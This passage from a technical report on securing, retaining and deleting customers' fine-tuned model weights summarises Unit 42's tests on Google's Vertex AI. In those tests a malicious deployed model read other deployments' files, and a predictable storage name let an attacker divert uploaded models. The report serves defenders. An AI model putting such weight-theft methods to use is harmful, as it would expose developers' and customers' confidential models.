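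Anthropic also limits which models customers can fine-tune. In February 2026, its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran on Anthropic's own service and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers' fine-tuned models ran only on Anthropic's service and Amazon's. The most capable model they were built from was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not consider capable enough to need its higher tier of security. Customer fine-tuning therefore created more models to protect, but none derived from Opus 4.6.

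### Exposures of customer models

A single break-in on a commercial service can expose many customer models. *ModeLeak*, a November 2024 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two flaws in Google's Vertex AI. The team deployed a malicious model in its own test project (Google uses projects to group a customer's resources). Through that model, the team could read every other model deployed in the project, including those from other teams.

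The files included adapters for tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for these models, so even their owner could not download them in the normal way. But the deployed models ran under an account with read-only access to the storage for all of them, which was enough to copy the files. The second flaw let anyone with permission to run a custom training job access all the data storage in the project.

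Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 does not report reaching the weights of Google's base models, so a thief would have had the customers' adapters but not the closed models needed to run them. The team also obtained complete copies of smaller machine-learning models of other kinds.

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, from June 2026, describes a later flaw in the software that customers use to upload their own models to Vertex AI. If a customer did not choose a storage location, the software picked one with a predictable name and checked that it existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who had already claimed that name would receive the customer's model. The flaw affected only customers whose default location did not yet exist in the region they were using.

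The attacker could also replace the uploaded model with a malicious one. If the customer deployed it, the attacker would get the serving system's credentials. In the test, those credentials gave access to files from other deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights. Google fixed the upload software in two releases, on 31 March and 15 April 2026. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of real attacks using the flaw. In February, Google had patched a similar flaw in a part of Vertex AI for recording experiments. That flaw also allowed attackers to steal other customers' models.

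The serving account in the 2026 test had the same name as in the 2024 test and could again read other deployments' files. Either the earlier fixes had left that access in place, or a later change had restored it. The two fixes Unit 42 describes in 2026 stop attackers from diverting uploads but don't reduce what the serving account can read, so an attacker who got into a serving machine another way might be able to read the same files.

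The best-known leaks of complete language models came from outside the developer's own systems or involved people it had given access to. In January 2024, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model from the French developer Mistral, which did not control the customer's systems. RAND cites this leak and the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama as evidence that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

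| Case | What people obtained or could have obtained | Developer's complete weights? | Real leak or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2023 | Meta's model | Yes | Leak |
| Mistral, 2024 | A model shared with an early-access customer | Yes | Leak |
| Vertex AI, 2024 | Customers' adapters and smaller models | None reported | Test |
| Vertex AI uploads, 2026 | Customers' uploaded and deployed models | None reported | Test |

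The Vertex AI tests show that a domain can be larger than its owner realises, since a customer who could not export a single adapter might reasonably have assumed that nobody else could export all of them. The tests are not evidence of how often thefts happen.

### Tracing a leaked copy

Customer copies have one security advantage over identical copies of the base, which is that each customer's training changes the weights differently. If a fine-tuned model appears online, the provider can work out whose it is. An exact copy will have the same fingerprint as a file in the registry. If someone has altered the file slightly, the fingerprint won't match, but the provider can subtract the base and compare the result with each customer's delta:

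```
Leaked model minus base       0.9   -2.1    0.2    1.1
Customer A's delta            1     -2      0      1
Customer B's delta           -1      0      2      1
```

Multiplying each leaked number by customer A's corresponding number and adding the results gives 6.2. The same calculation for customer B gives 0.6, so the leaked file almost certainly came from A's model. Real models have billions of numbers to compare, which makes an accidental match very unlikely.

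Knowing which customer's model was stolen doesn't reveal who stole it or from where. All copies of the insurer's finished model have the same weights, whether they came from the main store, a serving machine or a backup. To show which domain a stolen copy came from, the provider could make different tiny, harmless changes to the copy in each domain and record them. Each version would then need its own fingerprint in the registry.

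A careful thief can also remove the evidence. The method of Horwitz and colleagues recovers the base model from several merged models, with almost no trace of any customer's training. Averaging many full fine-tunes weakens each customer's changes, although the provider might still detect several of them. If the thief uses the model privately, the provider has no file to examine.

Tracing is most useful against people who have legitimate access and would fear being identified, such as the employee in the Mistral case. It does much less to deter a foreign criminal group, and it can't bring back weights that others have already downloaded.

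### Reducing the number of domains

A provider can reduce its risk without deleting any customer's model by restricting who can read the complete copies. The base model, full fine-tunes and saved merged models should be in a separate account from adapters and ordinary business data, with separate encryption keys. The people who administer the storage should not be able to use those keys, so that they can move or back up the files but not read them.

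For the insurer's 12 copies, this would mean encrypting the backups with a key that the backup administrators cannot use. Someone who broke into the backup store would get only unreadable files. If the provider also wiped the training machines' disks after the job, two of the four domains would remain, and the illustrative risk would fall from 0.4% to 0.2%.

Staff should have read access to complete copies only when they request it for a particular task, and should lose it automatically afterwards. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights and makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. It also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

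Programs need the same restrictions as people. Each deployment should have its own credentials, which let it read only the model it serves. This would have kept the malicious model from reading the others in both Vertex AI tests. For adapters on a shared base, the credentials should allow access only to that base and the adapters assigned to the machine. This protects customers whose adapters are assigned to other machines, but someone who takes over the machine can still steal the base.

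Customers can also limit the damage. Unit 42 advises them to separate test systems from production and to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones. They should also specify their own storage location when uploading a model.

An auditor can check the rule for serving machines by deploying a harmless test model and, using only that model's credentials, trying to list and read another deployment's files. Every attempt should fail, including attempts to read adapters, cached weights and files in other regions.

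## Setting how long checkpoints and finished models are kept

The number of files a provider stores depends on how many its fine-tuning jobs create and how long it keeps them. Tighter access controls make a break-in less likely, and a shorter retention period limits how many customers' models a thief would find if one occurred.

### How the retention period sets the size of the store

If a provider deletes every file at the same age, the store eventually settles at a fixed size:

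```
files in store  =  files created per day × days kept
```

Suppose a provider runs 100 jobs a day and each job saves three intermediate checkpoints. If the provider keeps them for 30 days, the total levels off at 9,000 checkpoints after 30 days, because the provider then adds and deletes 300 a day. If it never deletes them, the total grows by 109,500 a year. The table uses the sizes given earlier for Llama 3.1 70B.

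| Retention period | Checkpoints in store | Size as rank-16 adapters | Size as complete copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2,100 | 0.9 TB | 296 TB |
| 30 days | 9,000 | 3.7 TB | 1,269 TB |
| 90 days | 27,000 | 11 TB | 3,807 TB |
| No limit, after one year | 109,500 | 45 TB | 15,440 TB |
| No limit, after three years | 328,500 | 135 TB | 46,319 TB |

A large service may run far more jobs than this. OpenAI's customers trained hundreds of thousands of models in the eight months to April 2024, or at least 800 a day.

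The provider can also create fewer files. Together AI, which hosts and fine-tunes models for customers, saves one checkpoint per job by default. If the provider in the example did the same, its 30-day store would shrink from 9,000 files to 3,000.

A few permanent exemptions can undo a retention limit. If engineers mark 5% of the checkpoints to keep forever, those 15 files a day will outnumber all the ordinary checkpoints after about 19 months. For example, Kinetic deletes all output after 30 days by default, but *Checkpointing and Outputs*, part of Kinetic's cloud training manual, tells users who need a file for longer to copy it to storage with no deletion rule. It would be safer to let them postpone the deletion to a new fixed date.

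Backups can also make the real retention period longer. If a backup store keeps each file for 90 days after the original is deleted, a checkpoint with a 30-day retention period lasts 120 days, and the backup store holds 36,000 files.

Shorter retention does less to protect a closed base model, since a thief needs only one complete copy. The risk remains until the provider removes the last one from the store.

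### Providers' current rules

Five providers' guides give no automatic deletion date for finished models, and only one gives a retention period for intermediate checkpoints. *Secure Training*, from Fireworks, a company that fine-tunes and hosts models, sets that period at 30 days. Fireworks keeps the checkpoints so that customers can restart jobs, and deletes them earlier if a customer asks.

OpenAI keeps the "application state" of fine-tuning jobs (data that a feature needs to work) until the customer deletes it. This very probably includes the weights, since the customer can keep using the model. Customers can set an expiry date for uploaded training files, but OpenAI lists no such option for fine-tuning jobs, so the training examples can expire while the model trained on them remains.

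Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* explains that a finished job becomes a private model in the customer's project, but gives no retention period. The company can upload a job's output to a model registry as well as to its primary storage, and can also register intermediate checkpoints. An expiry date for the job would have to cover all these files.

Customers have more control on Tinker, the training service run by Thinking Machines. According to its *Manage Checkpoints* page, a customer can set a time limit when saving a checkpoint and change it later. Without a limit, Tinker keeps the checkpoint until the customer deletes it, as Amazon does with Nova checkpoints. Tinker uses separate file types for resuming training, running the model and downloading it, so a customer can have three files from the same point in training with different time limits.

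| Provider | Intermediate checkpoints | Finished models | What the provider deletes automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 30 days, or less on request | No period stated | Intermediate checkpoints |
| OpenAI | Last three of each job, until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them | Earlier checkpoints of the same job |
| Microsoft | No period stated | Free storage, no period stated | Deployments after 15 inactive days, but not the models |
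| Together AI | No period stated | No period stated | Nothing stated |
| Thinking Machines (Tinker) | Until the customer deletes them or a time limit passes | Until the customer deletes them or a time limit passes | Files whose time limit has passed |

The term "zero data retention" can mislead customers. Providers use it mainly for prompts and responses, so a customer who cares about model weights has to ask about them separately. OpenAI excludes fine-tuning jobs from zero data retention, so an organisation with the setting on can still have fine-tuned models in storage. Together AI turns the setting on for new organisations, but its description covers prompts and responses and doesn't mention trained weights. Fireworks applies zero data retention to requests by default but still keeps training checkpoints for 30 days.

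### Why unused models accumulate

Microsoft charges an hourly fee for every fine-tuned model deployed on its standard service, even if nobody uses it, but nothing for storing a model that isn't deployed. Customers therefore have a financial reason to delete the deployment but not the model. Microsoft also automatically deletes a deployment that is more than 15 days old and has received no requests for 15 days in a row, but this does not delete the model.

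Microsoft also offers a cheaper type of deployment for testing. *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (davevoutila, 2025) describes how customers can use it to run several candidate models at once and choose the best. The rejected candidates can stay in free storage indefinitely.

Some of Microsoft's advice adds to the buildup of unused models. In *Enterprise Best Practices for Fine-Tuning Azure OpenAI Models*, jakeatmsft (2025) warns that Azure may remove fine-tuned models after 15 days without use, and suggests sending them regular requests to prevent this. Microsoft's newer documentation applies the rule only to deployments, so customers don't need these requests to preserve the model itself.

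One request every two weeks is enough to keep a deployment running. Such requests also make an abandoned model look active, so a provider that deletes models by date of last use should require more than an occasional request. The same post recommends deploying every fine-tuned model in at least two regions. This is sensible protection against an outage, but it doubles the number of deployments that customers may forget.

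Together AI bills for each minute a dedicated model is running, even if it is idle. Customers can stop the charges without deleting anything by reducing the number of running copies to zero.

Charging for storage gives customers a reason to delete copies they don't need, but the charge may be too small to matter. Thinking Machines' *What's new* announces that each organisation can store up to 100 GB or 100 checkpoints on Tinker for free, whichever limit comes first, and then pays $0.10 per gigabyte per month. Storing a complete copy of the Llama model would cost about $169 a year at that rate, and storing the rank-16 adapter would cost 49 cents. Weights & Biases' *W&B Training Pricing* describes a similar system, which bills for adapter storage by total size and includes some free storage in every plan.

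The limit on the number of checkpoints is probably more effective for adapters. When a customer on the free plan reaches the limit, Tinker saves one last checkpoint and stops the session. The customer then has to delete checkpoints or start paying. A provider could also charge a small fee per stored model, whatever its size.

### Reasons to keep checkpoints

Checkpoints are most valuable while a job is running, because if a machine crashes, the job can go back to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI charges $100 an hour for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers, but it doesn't charge for work lost in a crash. Without a checkpoint, a crash 20 hours into a run would waste $2,000 worth of training at that price.

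Restarting a job requires only the latest checkpoint, and perhaps one spare in case the latest is damaged. On Tinker, a checkpoint used for restarting also stores two numbers for every trained weight, which are running averages that the training software uses to calculate the next update. Once the job finishes successfully, the provider no longer needs these checkpoints for a restart.

The checkpoint from a paused job may need to be kept for longer, because the customer might spend weeks reviewing the results before deciding whether to continue. Microsoft saves a checkpoint when a customer pauses training, and the customer can later deploy it or resume training from it.

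Customers may also need an earlier checkpoint if the finished model overfits, meaning it fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They often discover this only after testing the finished model for several weeks. If the earlier checkpoint is gone, they can train again for fewer epochs, but only if they still have the examples and pay for another run. With full fine-tuning, however, every checkpoint the provider keeps is another complete copy of the weights.

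Once the customer has chosen a version, the provider can delete the others. Its software should first check which version the customer is using. Microsoft lets customers deploy an intermediate checkpoint directly, so the version in use may not be the finished model.

Audits can justify keeping a model for years. If a policyholder disputes how an insurer's model sorted a claim two years ago, the insurer may need to run that version again on the same claim, and retraining usually wouldn't reproduce exactly the same weights. The insurer needs only the versions it used for real claims, so audits are a poor reason to keep every intermediate checkpoint. Many questions could be answered without the weights, using the recorded answers, test results and training settings.

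The main drawback of an audit copy is its long exposure to theft. At the illustrative risk of 0.1% a year used earlier, a store kept for six years has about a 0.6% chance of a break-in. At Tinker's price, six years of storage would cost about $1,015 for a complete copy or $3 for an adapter, but the adapter's base model would also have to be kept for all six years.

### Default periods for each kind of file

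A provider could start with the periods below, which are judgements based on how long each file is likely to be useful. Customers should be able to shorten them.

| File | Default period |
|---|---|
| Working copy of the base on training machines | Until the job ends |
| Checkpoints for resuming training | The latest two during the job, then 7 days |
| Intermediate checkpoints offered to the customer | 30 days after the job ends, or until the customer chooses a version |
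| Temporary complete copy made during merging or compression | 1 day |
| Finished complete copy | 90 days after last use, then replace it with a lossless delta |
| Finished adapter or delta | 12 months after last use |
| Audit copy | A fixed date, which a named person has to review every year |
| Adapter or delta whose closed base has shut down | 90 days after the shutdown, unless an audit requires it |

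Keeping checkpoints for seven days gives engineers time to notice a failed job and restart it. If a job is paused, the provider could keep its latest checkpoint for 30 days and warn the customer before deleting it.

Keeping customers' checkpoints for 30 days should allow enough time for most testing. Fireworks and Kinetic use the same period, although neither gives evidence that it is the best one. Providers whose customers test quickly could use 14 days, which would cut the number of stored files in the first example from 9,000 to 4,200.

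The retention period for a finished model should run from its last use instead of its creation date, so that the provider doesn't delete a model a customer relies on. An insurer might use a model only during annual renewals, which is why the table allows 12 months for adapters and deltas.

Complete copies have a shorter retention period because they are worth more to a thief. The provider can replace an idle complete copy with a lossless delta without changing the customer's model, as long as it keeps the base model in a separate access domain.

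The provider should warn the customer 30 days before deleting a finished model and again a week before. A customer who asks for more time should get a new expiry date, not a permanent exemption.

These defaults make a large difference even if most customers use adapters. Suppose 20 of the 100 daily jobs are full fine-tunes. Each produces three checkpoints for the customer, two for resuming and one finished model:

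```
Customer checkpoints     20 × 3 × 30 days   =  1,800
Resuming checkpoints     20 × 2 ×  7 days   =    280
Unused finished models   20 × 1 × 90 days   =  1,800
Total complete copies                          3,880
```

The provider would also have complete copies of models that customers still use. If it deleted nothing, these jobs would add 43,800 complete copies a year.

### Why a base has to outlast its adapters

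Adapters and deltas need their base, so the provider can delete a base only once every file that depends on it has expired.

One customer can delay the date when a provider can delete a base model. Suppose 1,000 adapters depend on the Llama model and 999 have expired. The last adapter is a 0.41 GB file, but to serve it the provider has to store 141 GB of base weights and load them whenever the customer uses the model. If the base model is closed, the provider also has to protect it to the same standard as when it had 1,000 customers.

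Merging the last adapter into its base would let the provider delete the separate base, but the merged model is itself a complete copy. With five adapters left, merging would replace one complete copy with five. Retraining the adapters on a newer base avoids both keeping the old base and making merged copies, but it costs money and requires the original training examples, which the customers may have deleted. Setting the same end date for all adapters on a base is usually simpler.

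Retiring a base model causes less difficulty when its weights are public, because a customer who has downloaded an adapter can still run it elsewhere with the public base. In May 2026, Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* listed 20 base models that Tinker would retire on 12 June, including several Llama and Qwen models. It doesn't cover what happens to the checkpoints customers trained on them.

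When the base model is closed, the provider's schedule determines how long customers can use models fine-tuned from it. In May 2025, davevoutila announced extended support from Microsoft for fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Customers could keep using these models for 12 months after the base retired, at no extra fee, and could deploy them in new regions during that time.

Microsoft later postponed the end date. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, gave it as 31 March 2027. By May 2026, Microsoft's lifecycle policy had moved it to 1 October 2027. The June 2026 schedule from Microsoft gives similar dates for other models:

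| Base model | Base retires | Earliest end of training for existing customers | Fine-tuned models stop running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4o mini | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 16 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

Microsoft doesn't state whether it stores these models as adapters or complete copies. It has to load the base weights to train a new version of GPT-4o, so it has to keep them until at least April 2027. If the fine-tuned models are adapters, it has to keep the base weights until October 2027. If they are complete copies, most of what is secret in the base weights remains in those copies until at least the same date.

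Customers can't tell from the retirement dates when the weights will be deleted. When support for a fine-tuned model ends, Microsoft's service returns errors to anyone who tries to use or deploy it, but the lifecycle policy gives no date for deleting the stored files.

### OpenAI's shutdown dates

The table shows the stages in which OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It combines the timetable OpenAI published in November 2026 with the October shutdowns from an earlier version.

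| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, Babbage and Davinci models |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create fine-tuning jobs |
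| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their fine-tuned versions |

The July rule gave customers another reason to keep using old models, because those who had used one in the past 60 days could still train more. The January dates leave little time to use a new model. For example, a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January will have the model for nine days.

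When OpenAI shuts down a model, the model stops accepting requests through OpenAI's standard interface, but OpenAI doesn't necessarily delete the weights. In some cases, OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which requires OpenAI to still have the weights.

Fine-tuned models could therefore remain in OpenAI's storage long after customers lose access to them. Customers have little reason to return to their accounts to delete models that no longer work. OpenAI may delete the files itself, but its timetable includes no date for doing so. Customers who want their models deleted should request this before the shutdown.

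After a developer shuts down a model, copies of the base weights held elsewhere still need protection. Fine-tuned GPT-4o models are due to stop on OpenAI's own service in January 2027 and on Microsoft's in October. Even if OpenAI deleted all its copies of GPT-4o in January, the weights on Azure would still need protection.

Providers could avoid this uncertainty by publishing, for every model, the date access ends and the date the weights are deleted. If a fine-tuned model's base shuts down on 14 January 2027, the fine-tuned weights would be deleted on 14 April under the 90-day default above. The base weights would need their own deletion date, after the last adapter or delta that depends on them has expired.

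## Deleting a customer's model and showing that it is gone

A file that has disappeared from a customer's account may still be in a backup, so a useful promise to delete it states which copies the provider will remove and by what date.

### Four meanings of "deleted"

People use "deleted" for at least four different states of a model:

| State | What can remain | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer answers | All the stored weights | The customer, by sending a request |
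| Its name is gone from the customer's account | Hidden files, caches and backups | The customer, by listing its models |
| The provider has removed the stored files | Backups and copies missing from the registry | The provider and its auditors |
| No recoverable copy remains anywhere | Nothing | Nobody can check this completely |

When Microsoft removes an idle deployment, the model reaches only the first state. Customers can also delete a fine-tuned model at any time. This removes its name from the account but doesn't show what has happened to the backups.

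Customers with confidential training data need the fourth state. The developer of a closed base model also needs it if the customer's model is stored as a complete copy of the weights, because one forgotten backup is enough to expose the base model.

### The steps in order

Before deleting anything, the provider should check whether a court order, an audit or another customer's delta still requires any of the files. It should then block new copies of the model, so that an automatic system doesn't send one to another server halfway through. The deletion itself has six steps:

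1. Delete every deployment, in every region and account. A running deployment holds the weights in memory and may write them back to a cache.
2. Delete the finished model, its intermediate checkpoints and any versions from earlier rounds of training.
3. Clear the serving caches, container images and copies in other regions.
4. Wait for the soft-delete and backup periods to end. Soft deletion hides a file but keeps it for a set time in case someone deleted it by mistake.
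5. Destroy the keys that encrypted the files.
6. Record the result, and keep the registry entry and its fingerprints so that the provider can recognise a copy that turns up later.

The insurer's full fine-tune left 11 copies of its trained weights, plus a working copy of the base that the provider should have wiped when training ended. Suppose the provider soft-deletes files for 30 days and keeps backups for 90 days after that:

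| Day | Event | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The insurer deletes its deployments, and the model stops answering | 11 |
| 0 | The insurer deletes the finished model, the second region's copy and three checkpoints, and their names disappear | 11 |
| 1 | The provider clears two serving caches | 9 |
| 30 | The soft-delete period ends, and the provider removes five files from its model stores | 4 |
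| 120 | The last backups expire | 0 |

The insurer sees nothing change after the first day, when all 11 copies still exist. The provider can shorten the exposure by destroying the keys on day 30, which makes the four backups unreadable 90 days before they expire. Destroying the keys on day 0 would shorten it further, but nobody could then undo a mistaken deletion. A customer who is sure about the deletion should be able to waive the recovery period.

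### How long deleted data can last

Google Cloud commits to deleting customer data within about six months (180 days) of a request. Its timetable, last updated in May 2024, has several stages, all within that limit:

| Stage | Google Cloud's stated time |
|---|---|
| Marking the data for deletion | Usually immediate, with a goal of 24 hours at most |
| Internal recovery period | Up to 30 days, depending on the service |
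| Removal from active systems | Generally about two months after the request |
| Expiry from backups | Within six months of the request |

Removal from active systems takes two months because most of Google's storage and database products don't overwrite deleted data immediately. They mark the space as available, and a process called garbage collection reclaims it periodically. Two months typically allows two major garbage collection cycles. Backups take longer because each one is a large snapshot of many customers' data, which Google keeps for a fixed period and then retires as a whole.

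Microsoft has the same 180-day maximum for customers who end their subscriptions. It keeps their data for 90 days, then deletes it within another 90, including cached and backup copies. This timetable is for ended subscriptions, so a customer who deletes one model but keeps the subscription should ask Microsoft for a separate figure.

Both commitments cover customer data in general, which may not clearly include trained weights. Google defines customer data as data that customers or end users provide through its services. A model that a customer uploads fits this definition, but a model that the provider trained on the customer's examples fits less obviously, so the contract should mention the weights explicitly.

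Some providers rent their storage from another company. Fireworks, for example, keeps uploaded training data in Google Cloud Storage. Such a provider can't promise to remove every trace sooner than its supplier does, unless it encrypts the files itself and destroys the keys.

### Shared matrices in deduplicated storage

In deduplicated storage, a stored model is partly a list of references to matrices that other models may also use. Deleting the model removes its references, and garbage collection later removes any matrix that no longer has one. The rest stay. Suppose customers A and B have models in the same store:

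```
Matrix     What it contains            What refers to it
M1         Unchanged base weights      Base, A's model, B's model
M2         Weights trained for A       A's model
M3         Weights trained for A       A's model, B's delta
```

When A deletes its model, only M2 is removed. Keeping M1 does A no harm, because A's training never changed it. But M3 contains results of A's training, and the provider has to keep it for as long as B needs its delta. Nothing in A's account would show that M3 still exists.

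To delete M3, the provider must first rebuild B's matrix, compute a new delta from the base, and check that it reproduces B's weights exactly. Computing every delta from the base, as recommended earlier for security, avoids this work.

Deduplication also conflicts with giving each customer a separate encryption key. If the provider encrypts identical matrices with different keys, the encrypted copies differ and the store can't deduplicate them. If it uses one key for everyone, it can't destroy that key when one customer leaves. A provider could use a shared key for the base weights and a separate key for whatever each customer's training changed.

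### Why an adapter is easier to delete

The provider can delete an ordinary adapter without changing the base model. If it misses a copy of the adapter, only the customer's secret remains at risk, but a missed complete copy of a closed model puts the developer at risk too. Complete copies are also more likely to be hard to find. An engineer may have split one into shards, built it into a container image or saved a compressed version for faster serving, and each of these must be deleted separately.

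The advantage disappears if anyone has merged the adapter into the base model, because deleting the adapter then leaves a complete model with the same training, possibly under another name. The provider should search the registry for merged models with the same parent job before it reports that the adapter is gone.

### Cryptographic erasure

A provider can make an encrypted file unreadable without overwriting it by destroying the key that decrypts it. This is called cryptographic erasure, and it takes a fraction of a second whatever the file's size. Google uses it in Cloud Storage, where it can make data unreadable before the systems overwrite the disks or the backups expire.

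Services usually arrange the keys in two layers. Fireworks' *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK)* describes the method. Fireworks encrypts each dataset or checkpoint with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with the customer's root key, which stays in the customer's own cloud account. Fireworks stores only the encrypted data key, so it must call the customer's key service to decrypt the key before it can read the file.

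```
Checkpoint 1   <-  data key 1   <-  customer's root key
Checkpoint 2   <-  data key 2   <-  customer's root key
Dataset        <-  data key 3   <-  customer's root key
```

Destroying every copy of data key 1 erases only the first checkpoint. Destroying the root key erases all three files and anything else the customer has stored under that key. To erase one model and keep the others, the provider needs a separate data key for each model.

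The main reference for this technique is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST published the current revision in September 2025 to replace the 2014 version. In the public draft from July, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) set conditions that amount to three tests for a stored model:

- The provider encrypted all the data before storing it, including any copies. If encryption began later, or nobody knows when it began, the provider shouldn't rely on this method.
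- The provider can destroy the key for this data without needing it for something else. The draft gives the example of a drive shared by several customers, where separate keys allow the operator to erase one customer's data when that customer leaves.
- The provider has destroyed every copy of the key, including those in backups or held by another party for safekeeping.

The encryption must also provide at least 128-bit security, according to a summary of the final version by the data-erasure company BitRaser. The final version clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable, which matters for cloud customers who hold their own keys.

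According to the draft, cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option for cloud storage. Customers can't reach the physical disks, and overwriting a file through the normal interface may miss data. Flash drives, for instance, write to spare areas that users can't address.

The method fails if any copy was left unencrypted or was encrypted with a different key. In the earlier sample registry entry, the insurer's key C-102 protects the model stores and the backup, but the provider's key P-9 protects the serving caches. If the insurer destroys C-102, both cached copies remain readable. The provider has to clear them separately, along with any weights in a server's memory.

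Replacing a key can cause a similar problem. Neither Microsoft nor Fireworks re-encrypts existing data when a customer switches to a new version of its key. Fireworks can also keep a customer's earlier root keys registered so that older files stay readable. A customer who destroys only the newest key may therefore leave the oldest checkpoints readable.

Only destroying every copy of the key counts as erasure, because disabling a key can be undone. Fireworks warns that data becomes permanently unrecoverable in either case, but also explains that access resumes if the customer re-enables the key. Disabling is useful while the customer investigates a problem.

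### What happens when a customer revokes its key

According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, revoking a key blocks new fine-tuning jobs, new deployments of fine-tuned models, and downloads of training data and results, but existing deployments continue to answer requests until someone deletes them. A later Microsoft page on one type of project in its Foundry service repeats the rule.

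This is probably because a running model no longer needs the key. Microsoft describes fine-tuned models as encrypted at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", which suggests that the service has already decrypted a deployed model's weights. A customer who revokes the key in an emergency must also delete every deployment, including those in other subscriptions.

Destroying a key on Azure also takes time. Microsoft requires customers to turn on soft delete and purge protection for the vault that holds the key. Azure then keeps a deleted key for 7 to 90 days, depending on the vault's settings, and nobody can remove it sooner. The delay protects customers from an attacker who tries to destroy their keys, but the encrypted models remain recoverable until it ends.

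If a customer turns off customer-managed keys for an Azure OpenAI resource, the service encrypts the data with Microsoft's own keys instead. The data is still readable, and the customer can no longer cut off access by revoking a key.

Fireworks cuts off access faster, but its customer-managed keys protect fewer files. After a customer revokes its key, new training jobs fail immediately. Running jobs can continue for about five minutes, until the temporary copy of the data key expires.

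| | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on what is already running | Deployed models keep answering until someone deletes the deployments | Training jobs fail after about five minutes |
| New training jobs | Blocked | Fail immediately |
| Finished weights | Protected in storage, but not while deployed | Not yet protected by the customer's key |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No separate rule stated | Protected for LoRA jobs |
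| Full fine-tuning | No exception stated | Not supported with customer-managed keys |

The gap at Fireworks matters because the finished adapter contains the most complete result of the customer's training. Fireworks plans to extend the keys to final weights. Until it does, revoking the keys leaves the finished adapter readable, and the customer has to delete it separately.

A customer with its own key can revoke it to make intermediate checkpoints unreadable in minutes, rather than waiting out Fireworks' 30-day retention period or asking its account team for earlier deletion. Destroying the key then makes this permanent, but the same key may protect datasets the customer still needs, so the customer should check first.

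Customers should also check which product a promise about keys covers. OpenAI warns customers who encrypt a workspace with their own key that its data can't be recovered if they lose the key. Customers shouldn't read this warning about workspace data as a promise about fine-tuned weights.

### What a customer can check

A customer can run several tests without the provider's help. It can send a request to every deployment and checkpoint by name, list its models in each region, and look for storage charges on the next bill. On Bedrock, a customer that uses its own key can also check that AWS has retired the grants for the deleted models.

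Fireworks' requests to use a customer's key appear in the customer's own cloud log, including requests that fail after the customer revokes the key. A failed request to decrypt a supposedly deleted checkpoint would show that some system still tried to read it. The absence of such requests is much weaker evidence that the checkpoint is gone, because an encrypted copy can sit in a backup for months without anyone opening it.

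None of these tests can show that every copy is gone. A copy on a disconnected disk would not respond to requests or appear in a list, and a copy decrypted before the deletion would generate no further key requests. The customer has to rely on the provider's records, an outside audit and a contract that penalizes the provider for a false promise.

Fireworks promises that customers can have stored data permanently deleted "with auditable confirmation". It also has several security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These certifications make it more likely that the company follows its procedures, but they don't confirm that it deleted a particular checkpoint, so the customer still needs a record of that deletion.

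NIST recommends a certificate for each piece of storage equipment that an organisation wipes. BitRaser's summary lists details such as the serial number, method, tool version and the people who checked the work. A cloud customer's files move among many disks, so a certificate organised by model would be more useful. For the insurer, it might look like this:

```
Model           claims-sorter, all versions from job 4417
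Request         Example Insurance, 1 March 2027
Deployments     2 deleted, 1 March
Serving caches  2 copies cleared, 2 March
Model stores    5 files removed, 31 March (fingerprints attached)
Keys            All data keys for these files destroyed, 31 March
Backups         4 files expired, 29 June
Exceptions      None
Checked by      Storage lead and external auditor
```

The simplest way for an auditor to test the procedure behind such a record is to create a harmless fine-tuned model, ask the provider to delete it, and then search every store for its fingerprints. After the stated maximum period, the auditor should also ask the backup team to try to restore the model. If the team succeeds, the provider's certificates for other customers are probably wrong too.

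A leaked copy can prove that deletion failed, but only if the thief took it after the deletion. If the insurer's model appeared online in 2028, its fingerprint or its difference from the base model could identify it. The provider would then need its access logs to work out when the theft happened.

### Methods for proving deletion

Researchers have designed tests that can prove a machine has erased its memory, under strict assumptions. In a proof of secure erasure, which Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed in 2010, a verifier sends a device enough random data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then requests a short code that the device can compute only if it has all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that had kept a 141 GB model would lack room for 141 GB of the data and couldn't compute the right code.

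The test works only if the verifier knows how much physical storage the device has. The NIST draft describes a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, but users can reach only 900 GB of it. Even if the verifier filled those 900 GB, the hidden 124 GB could hold about 300 of the rank-16 Llama adapters.

The device must also be unable to get help from another machine. If another machine stored the random data, the device could get the code from it and keep the model. In 2024, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues weakened this assumption with protocols, designed mainly for small, cheap devices, that allow outside help as long as communication with the helper is relatively slow. Even the weaker assumption is hard to satisfy in a data centre, where thousands of machines have fast connections to each other.

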